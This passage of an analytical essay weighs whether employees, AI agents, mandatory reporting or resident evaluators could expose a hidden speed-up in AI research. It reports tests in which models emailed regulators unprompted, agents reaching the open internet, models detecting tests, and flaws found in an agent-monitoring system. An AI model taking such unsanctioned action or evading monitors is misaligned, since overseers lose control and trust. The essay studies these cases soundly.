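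Readers of the 2016 paper soon found a different mistake. In *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a reader called nmrqip (2016) showed that the equation was wrong when the number of conspirators changed over time. Some of the paper's curves showed the probability that a secret had already come out falling over time, which is impossible. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) instead adds up the risk at each moment. The main results did not change, because they assumed a group of constant size.

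Automation would shrink the group, however, so the corrected method applies here. Suppose the number of people who know falls from 1,000 to 30 over a year, by the same percentage each month, and each has a 1 per cent annual chance of talking. The chance of a disclosure during that year is about 94 per cent, because most of the risk comes early, while the group is still large. Even this is too low, since people who leave a project do not forget what they saw. A company would face a greater risk of disclosure if hundreds of its staff had watched the speed-up begin before being moved elsewhere than if most had never known how fast research was going.

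### What changes when people influence one another

The model treats each person's decision as separate, but people who share a secret often wait for someone else to act. *Whistleblowing and diffusion of responsibility* (Choo, Grimm and colleagues, 2019) tested this with a game in which one player divided a pot of money among several others. Only some players knew the pot's size, and they could tell the rest. These insiders gained by speaking up when the pot was small, because the others might otherwise reject an offer that looked unfair, but speaking up about a large pot could benefit only other people.

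When only one insider could speak, close to 60 per cent did, whether the pot was large or small. When a second insider could also speak and there was nothing to gain, the share fell to 20 per cent. If two such insiders decide independently, the chance that at least one speaks is 36 per cent, so adding a second insider made a warning less likely. There was no such drop when insiders benefited from speaking.

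A warning about hidden acceleration is more like the unselfish case, since the employee usually suffers for it and the public benefits. The experiment suggests that a small team might be better at producing warnings than the simple model implies, because its members can't assume that one of a thousand colleagues will do it. Still, the players in a laboratory game did not risk a career or a fortune, and a drop between one insider and two is weak evidence about the difference between 30 and 1,000.

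Each person on a small team would probably also know more. A researcher who directs hundreds of agents can see how much work they do, and may see results from the whole project, while a member of a large staff would see only one part. The researcher is therefore better able to recognise a speed-up and describe it.

But the same person has more to fear. A company looking for the source of a leak would start with 30 suspects instead of 1,000. It would have chosen those 30, probably from people it trusted, and they are likely to be senior employees with a large stake in its success. Their friends may all be on the team. Grimes considers the possibility that removing people from a conspiracy spreads panic and distrust, which makes those who remain more likely to talk. If each person's willingness to talk rises in inverse proportion to the group's size, the overall risk of a leak stays the same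 and the company gains no secrecy. The same formula can describe the reverse case, in which a smaller group is more loyal or more frightened and the risk falls faster than the headcount.

We therefore can't tell from numbers alone how much protection automation would remove. Ross (2022) argues in *Can You Keep a Secret?* that the common objection that "someone would have talked" may count against a plot that needs many people, but does not rule out a small one that never has to recruit anyone else. Ross adds that even a large plot may take a long time to come out, because the people in it have reasons to be careful and investigations are slow. AI workers could let a small group carry out a project that used to need many people, and the objection would then not rule it out.

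### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project is the best-known attempt to keep a huge workforce from knowing the purpose of its work. It had 125,310 employees at its peak in June 1944, according to *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013). Many stayed only briefly, and turnover at the Hanford construction site in Washington state averaged 20 per cent a month. Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 people had worked on the project by August 1945, when the United States dropped the bombs on Japan.

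Very few Manhattan Project workers knew what they were making. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, everyone at the project's sites wore a badge that showed how much they could know. Construction workers and junior engineers usually had red or blue badges, and managers told them only what their jobs required. The leading scientists had white badges and generally knew that the aim was an atomic bomb. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, never employed more than a couple of thousand people during the war. Even if all of them had known, they would have been less than half of one per cent of everyone who worked on the project.

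The Manhattan Project strongly supports the automation argument in one respect, because it shows that hundreds of thousands of people can help build something without being able to warn anyone about it. That took fences, badges and a great deal of supervision. A company that uses AI agents for the same kind of routine work does not have to guard against workplace gossip among them.

Still, the secret was not especially well kept. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) reports that the project led to more than 1,500 investigations of unauthorised disclosures, about one for every 320 people who had worked on it by the end of the war. In March 1944 the Cleveland Press printed an account of a mysterious camp of scientists near Los Alamos. Its reporter had pieced the story together from rumours in Santa Fe, Wellerstein told the radio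 station WQXR. According to Wellerstein's *Narratives of Manhattan Project secrecy* (2013), it was an open secret among politicians and journalists in Washington that the army was working on a new weapon that used atomic energy.

The most damaging disclosures came from people close to the centre. At least three people at Los Alamos passed secrets to the Soviet Union: the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, and a machinist, David Greenglass. Three spies among roughly 2,000 people over about two years is an annual rate of around 1 in 1,300, three times the highest rate Grimes fitted. At that rate, the chance that at least one of 30 people would disclose a secret within six months is about 1 per cent.

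None of the three was trying to warn the American public. Soviet intelligence was getting reports from Los Alamos before Vice President Harry Truman had received a full briefing on the bomb. Secrecy had kept the project from most Americans, including many in government, but not from the foreign power that most wanted to copy it. An AI company's secrecy could likewise keep the public uninformed without stopping foreign spies. A spy wants technical details and has professional help getting them out, whereas an employee who wants to warn the public usually has neither training nor a handler.

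Outsiders could also have detected the secret work. Wellerstein notes that the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov inferred the existence of a bomb programme from the lack of new papers on nuclear fission. AI companies already publish much less of their best research than they used to, so a further drop in publication would be harder to notice.

A company would lack some of the help the army had. In June 1943, the director of the US Office of Censorship told editors not to mention atomic energy or atom smashing, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. Most workers also believed they were helping to win a war, and young men who lost their place on the project could be sent to fight. An AI company can sue former staff, but it can't censor newspapers. This would change if the government took over the project or classified its work.

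### Headcounts and secrecy rules today

So far the leading AI companies have been growing. OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who had recently left, wrote in *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025) that the company had grown from a little over 1,000 people to more than 3,000 in a year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in interviews that his company had grown from about 300 people to 800 in the first seven or eight months of 2024 and had about 2,500 by early 2026.

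The growth in staff does not refute the argument, because many of the new employees sell products, deal with customers or run offices. A company can hire thousands of people while the number who understand its most advanced research stays flat or falls. But the growth shows that heavy use of AI agents has not yet replaced most employees. As long as people have to step in on many of the agents' longer tasks, those people will know how much the agents can do.

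Automation may already be reducing what staff learn by accident. When OpenAI's researchers asked a question in their technical help channel, other people learned something about the researchers' work. If agents now answer most of those questions, people may learn less about their colleagues' work even though nobody has imposed a new rule.

Companies also set formal limits on what their staff can know or access. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had begun to restrict knowledge of its most sensitive projects to approved groups, known internally as tents. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, staff were expected to check that a colleague was in the right tent before discussing it in shared office space. The company also kept some of its technology on computers with no internet connection. In May 2025 Anthropic announced tighter protection for its model weights, the numbers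 that make up a trained model. It limited how fast data could leave the systems that hold them and required a second person to approve some kinds of access.

Both companies had good reason to do this. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without paying for its training, and a rival who learned of a new training method could use it within weeks. But some of these measures also make it harder for employees to warn others. They can keep a researcher from learning that a new model exists, and anyone who does know about it also knows which colleagues the company would question after a leak. Software that stops someone from copying a training method will probably also stop them from copying a chart of how fast research is progressing.

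The conflict is less severe for weights than for knowledge. Employees don't need a copy of a model to warn that it is doing most of the research, so a company can guard its weights very closely without hiding the pace of progress from its staff. It could also tell everyone what share of research the agents do while keeping the methods secret. The conflict is harder to resolve when the new method is itself the evidence, because anyone who can prove that research has sped up can also reveal how to speed it up. The company can then fairly say that it has to limit who knows.

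### Could the AI workers raise the alarm?

If AI systems replace human researchers, they might also report wrongdoing in their place. In tests, some models have reported apparent wrongdoing without being asked to. Anthropic's May 2025 system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 4 describes a test in which the model worked for a fictional drug company and found evidence of falsified clinical trials. The model had access to email and instructions to act boldly on its values, and it wrote to US regulators. Anthropic said that earlier models had sometimes done similar things, but less readily.

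Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?*, studied whistleblowing by AI models more systematically by putting models from several companies into staged cases of misconduct and counting how often each contacted outsiders on its own initiative. The rates varied widely between model families. Models reported more often when their instructions urged them to act morally, and less often when their task was complex or they had a detailed procedure to follow and more tools for doing something else.

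These results are discouraging for anyone who hopes AI workers will expose a secret speed-up. Automated research consists largely of complex tasks with detailed procedures and many tools, and the company writes the instructions. The tests also involved obvious wrongdoing, such as a falsified trial. An agent asked to make training more efficient would see nothing comparable, and may be unable to tell that the public doesn't know about its work. If the company erases the agent's memory after each task, the agent can't notice that this month's research went faster than last month's.

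Adding copies of an AI model raises the chance of a warning less than adding people would. Ten thousand copies of one model share the same training, so they are likely to have the same attitude to reporting. If the model is at all willing to report, some copy will probably find a reason to, but extra copies make little difference if the company has trained it not to. Any message a copy sends also has to get past the systems that record its work and control its connections.

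Companies also have legitimate reasons to discourage such reports. A model can misread a situation, or someone can plant false evidence to make it accuse an innocent person. To the people responsible for controlling it, a model that sends confidential files to outsiders against its instructions looks much like one that is trying to escape. In the constitution it published in January 2026, which describes how it wants Claude to behave, Anthropic asks Claude to more or less rule out unauthorised whistleblowing for now. Anthropic accepted that such reports could be justified in principle, but did not think Claude's judgement was good enough yet or that society was ready to handle them.

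It would be safer to let models report through a channel that people had agreed on beforehand. A model could flag a concern to a board member or an outside evaluator, who would check it against the company's records before acting. The model would not be free to contact whomever it liked. But the company would have to set up the channel and leave it in place, and a company determined to hide its progress would have little reason to do either.

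## The view that required reporting and resident evaluators should do the job

Staff can warn the public only if someone is willing to risk a career at the right moment. Some researchers and company leaders would rather not depend on that. They want companies to report regularly on how they use their own models, and resident evaluators to check those reports. A resident evaluator is an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access to a company's models, staff or records. It would then be part of someone's job to find out whether research had become alarmingly fast, so no employee would have to decide that alone.

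In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company host resident evaluators, and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever its rivals did. He compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) quotes and attacks the passage containing this comparison.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives a practical reason for using resident evaluators. Until recently, outside testers often received a model shortly before its release, but some of the most severe risks may arise while a company is using the model internally, often long before then. Apollo was preparing to become a resident evaluator itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion. Its point about timing still applies to hidden acceleration, because a test just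 before release can show what a model can do but not how much research it has already done.

### What companies would report

Charnock and colleagues propose a list of questions about internal models' capabilities, use, safeguards and governance. Several would help to detect a speed-up:

- How do internal models score on tests of AI research, such as RE-Bench?
- How far are their abilities ahead of those of public models?
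- What share of the company's internal AI use runs on them?
- Do they work without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days?
- What proportion of changes to the training process does a human expert review?

Companies would answer whenever their internal use changed significantly, and at least every 90 days. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen measures. Companies already have the data for some, such as the number of researchers they employ. Others would need new tools, such as software that records how researchers spend their time.

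Suppose AI doubled the speed of research at one company. The main measures from the two papers would probably respond as follows.

| Measure | If research doubled in speed | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tests | They would rise about twice as fast | Scores stop rising once models can do nearly all the tasks |
| Compute needed to reach a fixed score | It would fall much faster | Better data or larger training runs can also lower it |
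| Internal models' lead over public ones | It would widen if releases kept to the same schedule | A company can describe the lead in vague terms |
| Share of compute that runs AI for internal work | It would probably rise | It also depends on demand from customers |
| Compute as a share of research spending | It would probably rise | Changes in chip prices or salaries also affect it |
| Researchers' use of time | They would write less code and review more of the agents' work | A change in company priorities can have the same effect |
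| Staff estimates of time saved | They would probably grow | People may misjudge how much AI helps them |
| Number of researchers | It might fall | People may become more valuable until AI can do the whole job |

Compute savings would give one of the clearest signals of acceleration. If the compute a company needs to reach the same score normally falls to a third of the previous year's amount, at twice the pace of progress it would fall to a ninth. But measuring this properly can mean training extra models that the company has no other use for.

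Test scores, compute savings and the lead over public models show how fast AI is improving. The other measures show only how much of the work AI does. Agents could write nearly all of a company's code while its researchers still waited weeks for each training run to finish.

People can draw very different conclusions from even a precise figure for automation. Anthropic disclosed that its staff felt about four times as productive with a model called Claude Mythos Preview, but estimated that they would need roughly ten times that gain to double the overall pace of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that progress would double once people worked about five times as fast, which would make a fourfold gain nearly enough. According to Brinsa, Anthropic staff put the gain at about 12 times in informal polls by October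 2026, though METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

Figures for code are also hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), writing for METR, calculated that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' output, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagreed. These disputes are a reason to make companies report the underlying numbers as well as their conclusions.

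Charnock and colleagues prioritise four disclosures because they would be useful and place little burden on companies. These cover the model behaviour a company monitors and how it plans to respond, its safeguards, the gap between its internal and public models, and the share of training changes that experts review. Only the gap between models relates directly to the pace of development, and companies would need to describe it just in broad terms.

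They also considered asking how long each internal model had been in use, but gave this question lower priority. METR's experience at Anthropic suggests it deserves higher priority. Brinsa considers the date a model became available to most employees one of the most useful dates in METR's assessment, because it puts unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones. A company could report that date in one line without revealing how it built the model.

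Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the most sensitive figures in confidence, possibly as totals for the whole industry. Totals would protect trade secrets but could hide a speed-up at a single company. If one of five equally fast companies doubled its pace and the others did not change, the industry average would rise by only 20 per cent.

### What the law already requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers both internal use and released models. Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk from using their own models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set out in writing. The summaries are confidential. Developers have 15 days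 to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

A company could double the speed of its research without mentioning it in any of these summaries. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A company that judged that faster research did not raise this risk could leave out the pace and still comply. Charnock and colleagues also point out that the law does not specify what information about internal deployment a company must give.

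SB 53 also allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, but the frameworks commit companies to little. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 per cent. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions such as pausing development, which makes it hard to show that a company has violated its framework.

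New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires confidential quarterly summaries of risk from internal use and shortens the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents to 72 hours. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to have an independent audit every year, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could catch a misleading report, but a year is a long time to wait between audits if research has doubled in speed.

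The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to covering acceleration. Companies that sign it must describe how they have used a model and how they expect to use it, including to develop other models. But like SB 53, the code does not specify which facts about internal deployment the description must contain.

### Evaluators inside the companies

METR's early reviews of Anthropic depended heavily on what the company chose to share. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal version of the August 2026 report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, though it did neither.

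Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a closer arrangement on 15 October, in which the company had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company also gave the six team members equipment and a workspace. Anthropic cannot veto the team's reports but can require narrow redactions. It says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. It is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, which have less access and more limited rights to publish.

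METR's eleven-week study of acceleration at Anthropic had started before this announcement. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's staffing for the study was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They saw test scores for unreleased models and internal training data, and could ask researchers what the numbers meant. Brinsa reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked to try the unreleased models nor received access to them. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also lacked unrestricted access to the company's internal systems.

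OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The last two study what happens inside AI models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) sets out the terms of the agreements. The company had supported outside tests of early model versions since GPT-4. METR's *Updates* also list a three-week exercise, published in October, in which one employee each from METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

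| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like access for six people | Limited to a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Publication | METR publishes its results, and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish independently |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Delay | METR published its acceleration study a week after finishing work at the company | OpenAI can request a delay |
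| Ending the arrangement | No law obliges Anthropic to continue | No law obliges OpenAI to continue |

METR's access at Anthropic appears to be deeper, while OpenAI depends less on a single organisation's judgement. A delay could matter as much as a redaction, since a finding about the pace of research loses value every month it stays private. Redactions can also be broad. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the acceleration study, and it used this right heavily. METR kept the right to say when material had been removed and whether its findings depended on it.

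The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. The companies could not send them away, as they can under a voluntary arrangement. The draft would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, so a finding that research had doubled in speed could have direct consequences. However, most of its measures would take 18 months to start, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). If models' time horizons kept growing at their recent pace, they would be 32 times longer by then. The evaluators would also be little help to the public if the government wanted to keep the acceleration secret.

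### What reports and evaluators could miss

Companies still choose much of what they measure. By February 2026, Anthropic's models had reached the top of most of its autonomy tests. The company therefore judged the risk from automated research mainly from a survey of 16 of its staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

Companies also choose how to word their reports. The public version of Anthropic's August report put the speed-up below two, but METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". A rule requiring Anthropic to report the number itself would have given it less choice over the wording.

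Reported acceleration also depends on the method used to measure it. METR's main analysis of benchmark scores found that Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025. Other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and METR said most of them fitted the data about equally well. A company free to pick its own method could therefore report almost no acceleration, or nearly a tripling, without stating anything false. Regulators could prevent this by setting the method in advance, although they would have to update it as models outgrew the tests.

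SE Gyges objects that METR cannot hold Anthropic to account because it has too few staff, its ties to Anthropic are too close, and Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that accountants with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

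The financial ties look weaker. Anthropic did not pay METR for the acceleration study, though it gave METR free use of its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis. METR is funded by donations and promises to disclose conflicts of interest that it can't remove. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it does not need an AI company's money to survive.

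METR needs access from the companies it evaluates, and an evaluator that embarrasses its host may not be invited back. METR did publish doubts about whether Anthropic was still below its early warning threshold, which counts against the charge that METR is too deferential. But nobody yet knows what would happen if a resident evaluator wanted to publish something that might force its host to stop work.

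A report can also be accurate but leave out what matters. Charnock and colleagues accept that outsiders without access to a company's models and systems would struggle to verify what it reports. They think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because regulators could later hold a written record against them. But that record deters a company only if someone eventually learns the truth. Charnock and colleagues also warn that a company might be discouraged from examining its own governance closely if it has to publish the findings.

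Resident evaluators can find some omissions, but the public may not hear about them. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies let METR use their most capable internal models, but they had to approve any non-public information it disclosed. Companies have a reason to insist on approval. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions in the acceleration study made it harder to check, but argued that the details could show other laboratories how to speed up. METR said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

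Evaluators also need staff who will talk to them frankly, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October may make others more cautious. One of the three linked the dismissals to contacts with METR, while OpenAI says they were not about safety concerns.

### Reports that staff can contradict

METR relied on employees at Anthropic as well as on documents. One employee explained that coding up a single idea used to cost a researcher a day or two, so some experiments never happened, and that with AI's help the team now ran many more of them. METR could not have gotten that explanation from a table of test scores. Staff can also tell an evaluator which records to ask for.

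Reports can in turn help staff by giving them specific claims to check. If a company reported that its internal models rarely worked for more than an hour without human steering, an engineer who saw them run for days without steering every week could contradict the report without revealing a training method. A false report could also be illegal even when fast research is legal, if it bears on catastrophic risk, because SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about that risk.

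Employees who know the truth make it riskier for the company to file a false report. Suppose, for illustration, that a resident evaluator has a 30 per cent chance of discovering a false report, and that each of 300 informed employees has a 0.2 per cent chance of exposing it. If they all act independently, the chance that at least one employee exposes the report is about 45 per cent, and the chance that either an employee or the evaluator does is about 62 per cent. With only 30 informed employees, those chances fall to 6 per cent and 34 per cent. A false report may also create new witnesses, since the people who compile the figures have to join in the lie or fail to notice it.

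For this to work, employees have to know what the company has reported, because they can't contradict a confidential summary they have never read. Regulators could require companies to show each team the parts that concern its own work, much as Baker and colleagues proposed for checking international agreements. The claims also have to be specific, since a statement that AI has made research "significantly faster" is hard to disprove.

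Evaluators would make it easier to handle mistaken accusations. An employee who sees only part of the company's work may wrongly think a company report is false. An evaluator with access to company-wide records could check the claim without making trade secrets public, and could tell the employee if there was an innocent explanation. This would suit employees who are worried but not certain enough to go to a newspaper. Amodei's proposal already gives evaluators the job of reporting incidents, but employees would need to be sure that the company could not find out who had spoken to the evaluators.

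The two checks could still fail together. A company that confined a project to 30 trusted people would probably hide it from the evaluators too. To guard against this, evaluators need records of all the company's computing use, not just that of the projects it has disclosed, because a project with few staff may still use a large share of the company's chips.

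## What AI company staff have disclosed since 2024

AI company staff have often warned the public since 2024, but they have seldom revealed how fast research is moving inside their companies. Most disclosed fears, security lapses or complaints about priorities. The best figures on the pace of research came from the companies' own publications and from METR. The table lists the main cases apart from the Right to Warn letter.

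| Who and when | What was new | Channel | What followed | Did it reveal the pace of research? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, OpenAI, April 2024 | Worries about weak security; a planning date for advanced AI | Memo to board members; document sent to outside researchers | OpenAI dismissed him | Barely: a date, but no measurements |
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | His safety team was short of computing power | Posts on X | OpenAI dissolved the team | Barely: one detail about the use of chips |
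| Self-described Huawei employee, July 2025 | Claim that a team passed off rivals' models as its own | Anonymous post on GitHub | Huawei's AI lab denied copying | Yes: progress was slower than it looked |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September and October 2026 | Staff no longer check AI-written code very carefully | X, interviews, testimony | Lawmakers called for urgent action | A little: how far AI has taken over coding |
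| 394 OpenAI employees, 2026 | The number willing to sign | Petition | The term "pacing" spread | No |
| David Robinson, OpenAI, October 2026 | The lead author of its safety reports thought its culture was broken | Essay in The Atlantic | OpenAI said it kept improving its safeguards | No: it concerned the pace of launches |
| Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, OpenAI, October 2026 | A dispute over contact with outside safety groups | Open letter after their dismissal | OpenAI defended the dismissals | No |
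| More than two dozen sources, November 2026 | Many staff thought unreleased models unsafe to release | Anonymous interviews with Axios | Both companies issued statements | Partly: a large lead over public models, but no figures |

### The departures of 2024

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. He had worked on its superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. In a June interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he had written in a memo that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign states from stealing its main secrets, and had shared the memo with some board members after a serious security incident. He said the alleged leak was a document on preparing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the work people do. He had sent it to three outside researchers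 for comment after removing what he considered sensitive. He said that when he asked which part was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. OpenAI said the security concerns he raised did not lead to his departure.

If Aschenbrenner's account is right, OpenAI treated even a rough planning date as a secret. His essay *Situational Awareness*, published the same month, predicted that AI could automate AI research by about 2027 and then fit a decade of progress into a year or less. He wrote that it rested on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip. Readers therefore could not use this former insider's forecast to check how fast OpenAI was moving.

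Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, led the company's superalignment team until both left in May 2024. OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20 per cent of its computing power, but Leike wrote when he left that the team had been "struggling for compute", as the legal publication Lawfare recounts. How a company divides its computing power is among the best evidence of acceleration, and Leike disclosed part of that division. But he did not say how the computing power was used instead. If it went to serving customers, research may not have sped up at all.

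In August, Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that resignations had greatly reduced the number of AGI safety researchers at OpenAI. The magazine named eight who had left, including the co-founder John Schulman. In September, William Saunders, another former OpenAI researcher, told the US Senate that companies were racing ahead without knowing how to make advanced AI safe, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports insiders who want to speak up. By the autumn of 2024, outsiders had good evidence that many safety staff distrusted OpenAI, but they had no better way to measure its research than before.

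### Staff accounts of speed in 2025

The clearest staff disclosure about pace came from China, and it suggested that progress was slower than it looked. In July 2025 the research group HonestAGI compared the internal parameters of Huawei's newly published Pangu Pro MoE with those of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B. The correlation was 0.927, whereas similar models usually score no higher than 0.7. An anonymous author who claimed to work at Huawei then posted a long account on the code-sharing site GitHub. According to AIWI's *INSIDE AI #16*, the post alleged that one Huawei team had repeatedly taken trained models from competitors, first Qwen 2.5 and then DeepSeek-V3, and presented them as its own, which let it show rapid progress without training from scratch. The author also reported hearing from colleagues that the team deliberately trained on dirty data to remove traces of Qwen. Another team,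 according to the post, struggled to train large models honestly on Huawei's own chips.

Huawei acknowledged using open-source code, which it called common practice, and its AI lab denied copying Qwen. Nobody outside the company has confirmed the anonymous account. As with the secret weapons programmes, outsiders had grounds for suspicion before the insider spoke, and the insider offered an explanation for what the outsiders had found. Outsiders could test the model only because Huawei had published it. If a company kept a model for internal use, outsiders could not compare its parameters with those of other models, and an anonymous post would lack that supporting evidence.

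That summer, two other insiders disclosed something about the speed of work at their companies without issuing a warning. Tijmen Blankevoort, who was leaving Meta, wrote an internal essay arguing that fear of dismissal, unstable teams and a wavering vision had slowed the nearly 2,000 people working on its Llama models. More than 100 colleagues contacted him in support. Calvin French-Owen's mostly admiring post about OpenAI described how about 17 people took Codex, its coding agent, from the first line of code to public launch in seven weeks. Outsiders tracking the pace of AI research might learn as much from informal accounts of work like these as from formal warnings, although a seven-week product launch is weak evidence of how quickly the underlying models improve.

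### The resignations of 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 with a post on X. He wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology might wipe out humanity before 2030, and that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Fortune (2026) reported that the post had more than 150 million views within two days. Its reporter complained that the post left the public unsettled and unsure what to do next.

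Coxon was well placed to know about pace because he had spent three years at the two companies working on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, though he had been at Anthropic for only four months. In Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors. He worried that pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners, and that models were becoming harder to monitor because they could detect when someone was testing them. He gave no figures for the speed of research.

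Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that on 6 September, two days before Coxon's post, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI also released figures on how long its agents worked. The announcement contained much better evidence of acceleration than Coxon's resignation did, but Coxon's post started what Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, called a frenzy. Dozens of members of Congress demanded urgent action, though the Republican leadership gave no sign of treating the matter as pressing and one senior Democrat thought Coxon was wrong.

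Current staff supported Coxon openly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that AI developers believed their technology could cause human extinction. Only one current employee had signed the Right to Warn letter by name two years earlier, so some staff had become more willing to speak publicly. But they were agreeing with a fear that their chief executive had often expressed, which is much safer than contradicting the company's account of its research.

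Coxon went a little further under questioning. CBS News' October report *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* ran with a video about testimony by an "Anthropic whistleblower". The whistleblower was almost certainly Coxon, who testified to the New York City Council on 5 October. The other two former researchers at the hearing were Kokotajlo, from OpenAI, and Alex Turner, from Google DeepMind. Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who runs its tests of advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

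Coxon told the council that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI on the current path. He also said that AI now wrote most of the code at these companies and that staff no longer checked it very carefully (Stan, 2026, *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*). Anthropic had already published the growth in its engineers' code in *When AI builds itself*. The disclosure about weaker checking was more valuable because companies have little reason to advertise it. It also supports the view that automation shrinks the group able to warn even if headcount stays the same, because engineers who approve code without reading it may know less and less about what their company is building.

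The other witnesses revealed less about research. Kokotajlo said that OpenAI took days to discover that its agents had reached the open internet during a test in July, but he had left the company two years earlier. Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly one in three and said that Google signed a Pentagon contract while senior policy staff were still reviewing safeguards he had proposed.

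David Robinson, who had led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned from the company that autumn. In an Atlantic essay on 3 October he argued that moving from launch to launch left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He wrote that trial and error guaranteed periodic failures and that their scale was growing, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI replied that it kept improving its safety measures. Robinson's complaint bears on the pace of launches, but that pace is already public, and a company could slow its releases while its research accelerated.

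Joe Benton and Josh Engels also resigned in 2026. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) points out that others had already given much the same warning as Coxon. When several insiders give the same warning, it is harder to dismiss any one of them as an eccentric, but their shared fear does not confirm that research has sped up.

The largest collective statement was *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition signed by 394 OpenAI employees. "Pacing" means deliberately controlling how fast AI advances. OpenAI already had more than 3,000 staff in mid-2025, so the signers were at most about 13 per cent of the company. If each signer independently had a 1 per cent chance per year of disclosing a confidential figure, the chance that at least one would do so within a year would be about 98 per cent. No such figure from a signer has become public. Signers may be unwilling to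 reveal how fast AI is advancing even though they are publicly concerned about it, or they may see no need to when the company publishes some figures of its own.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

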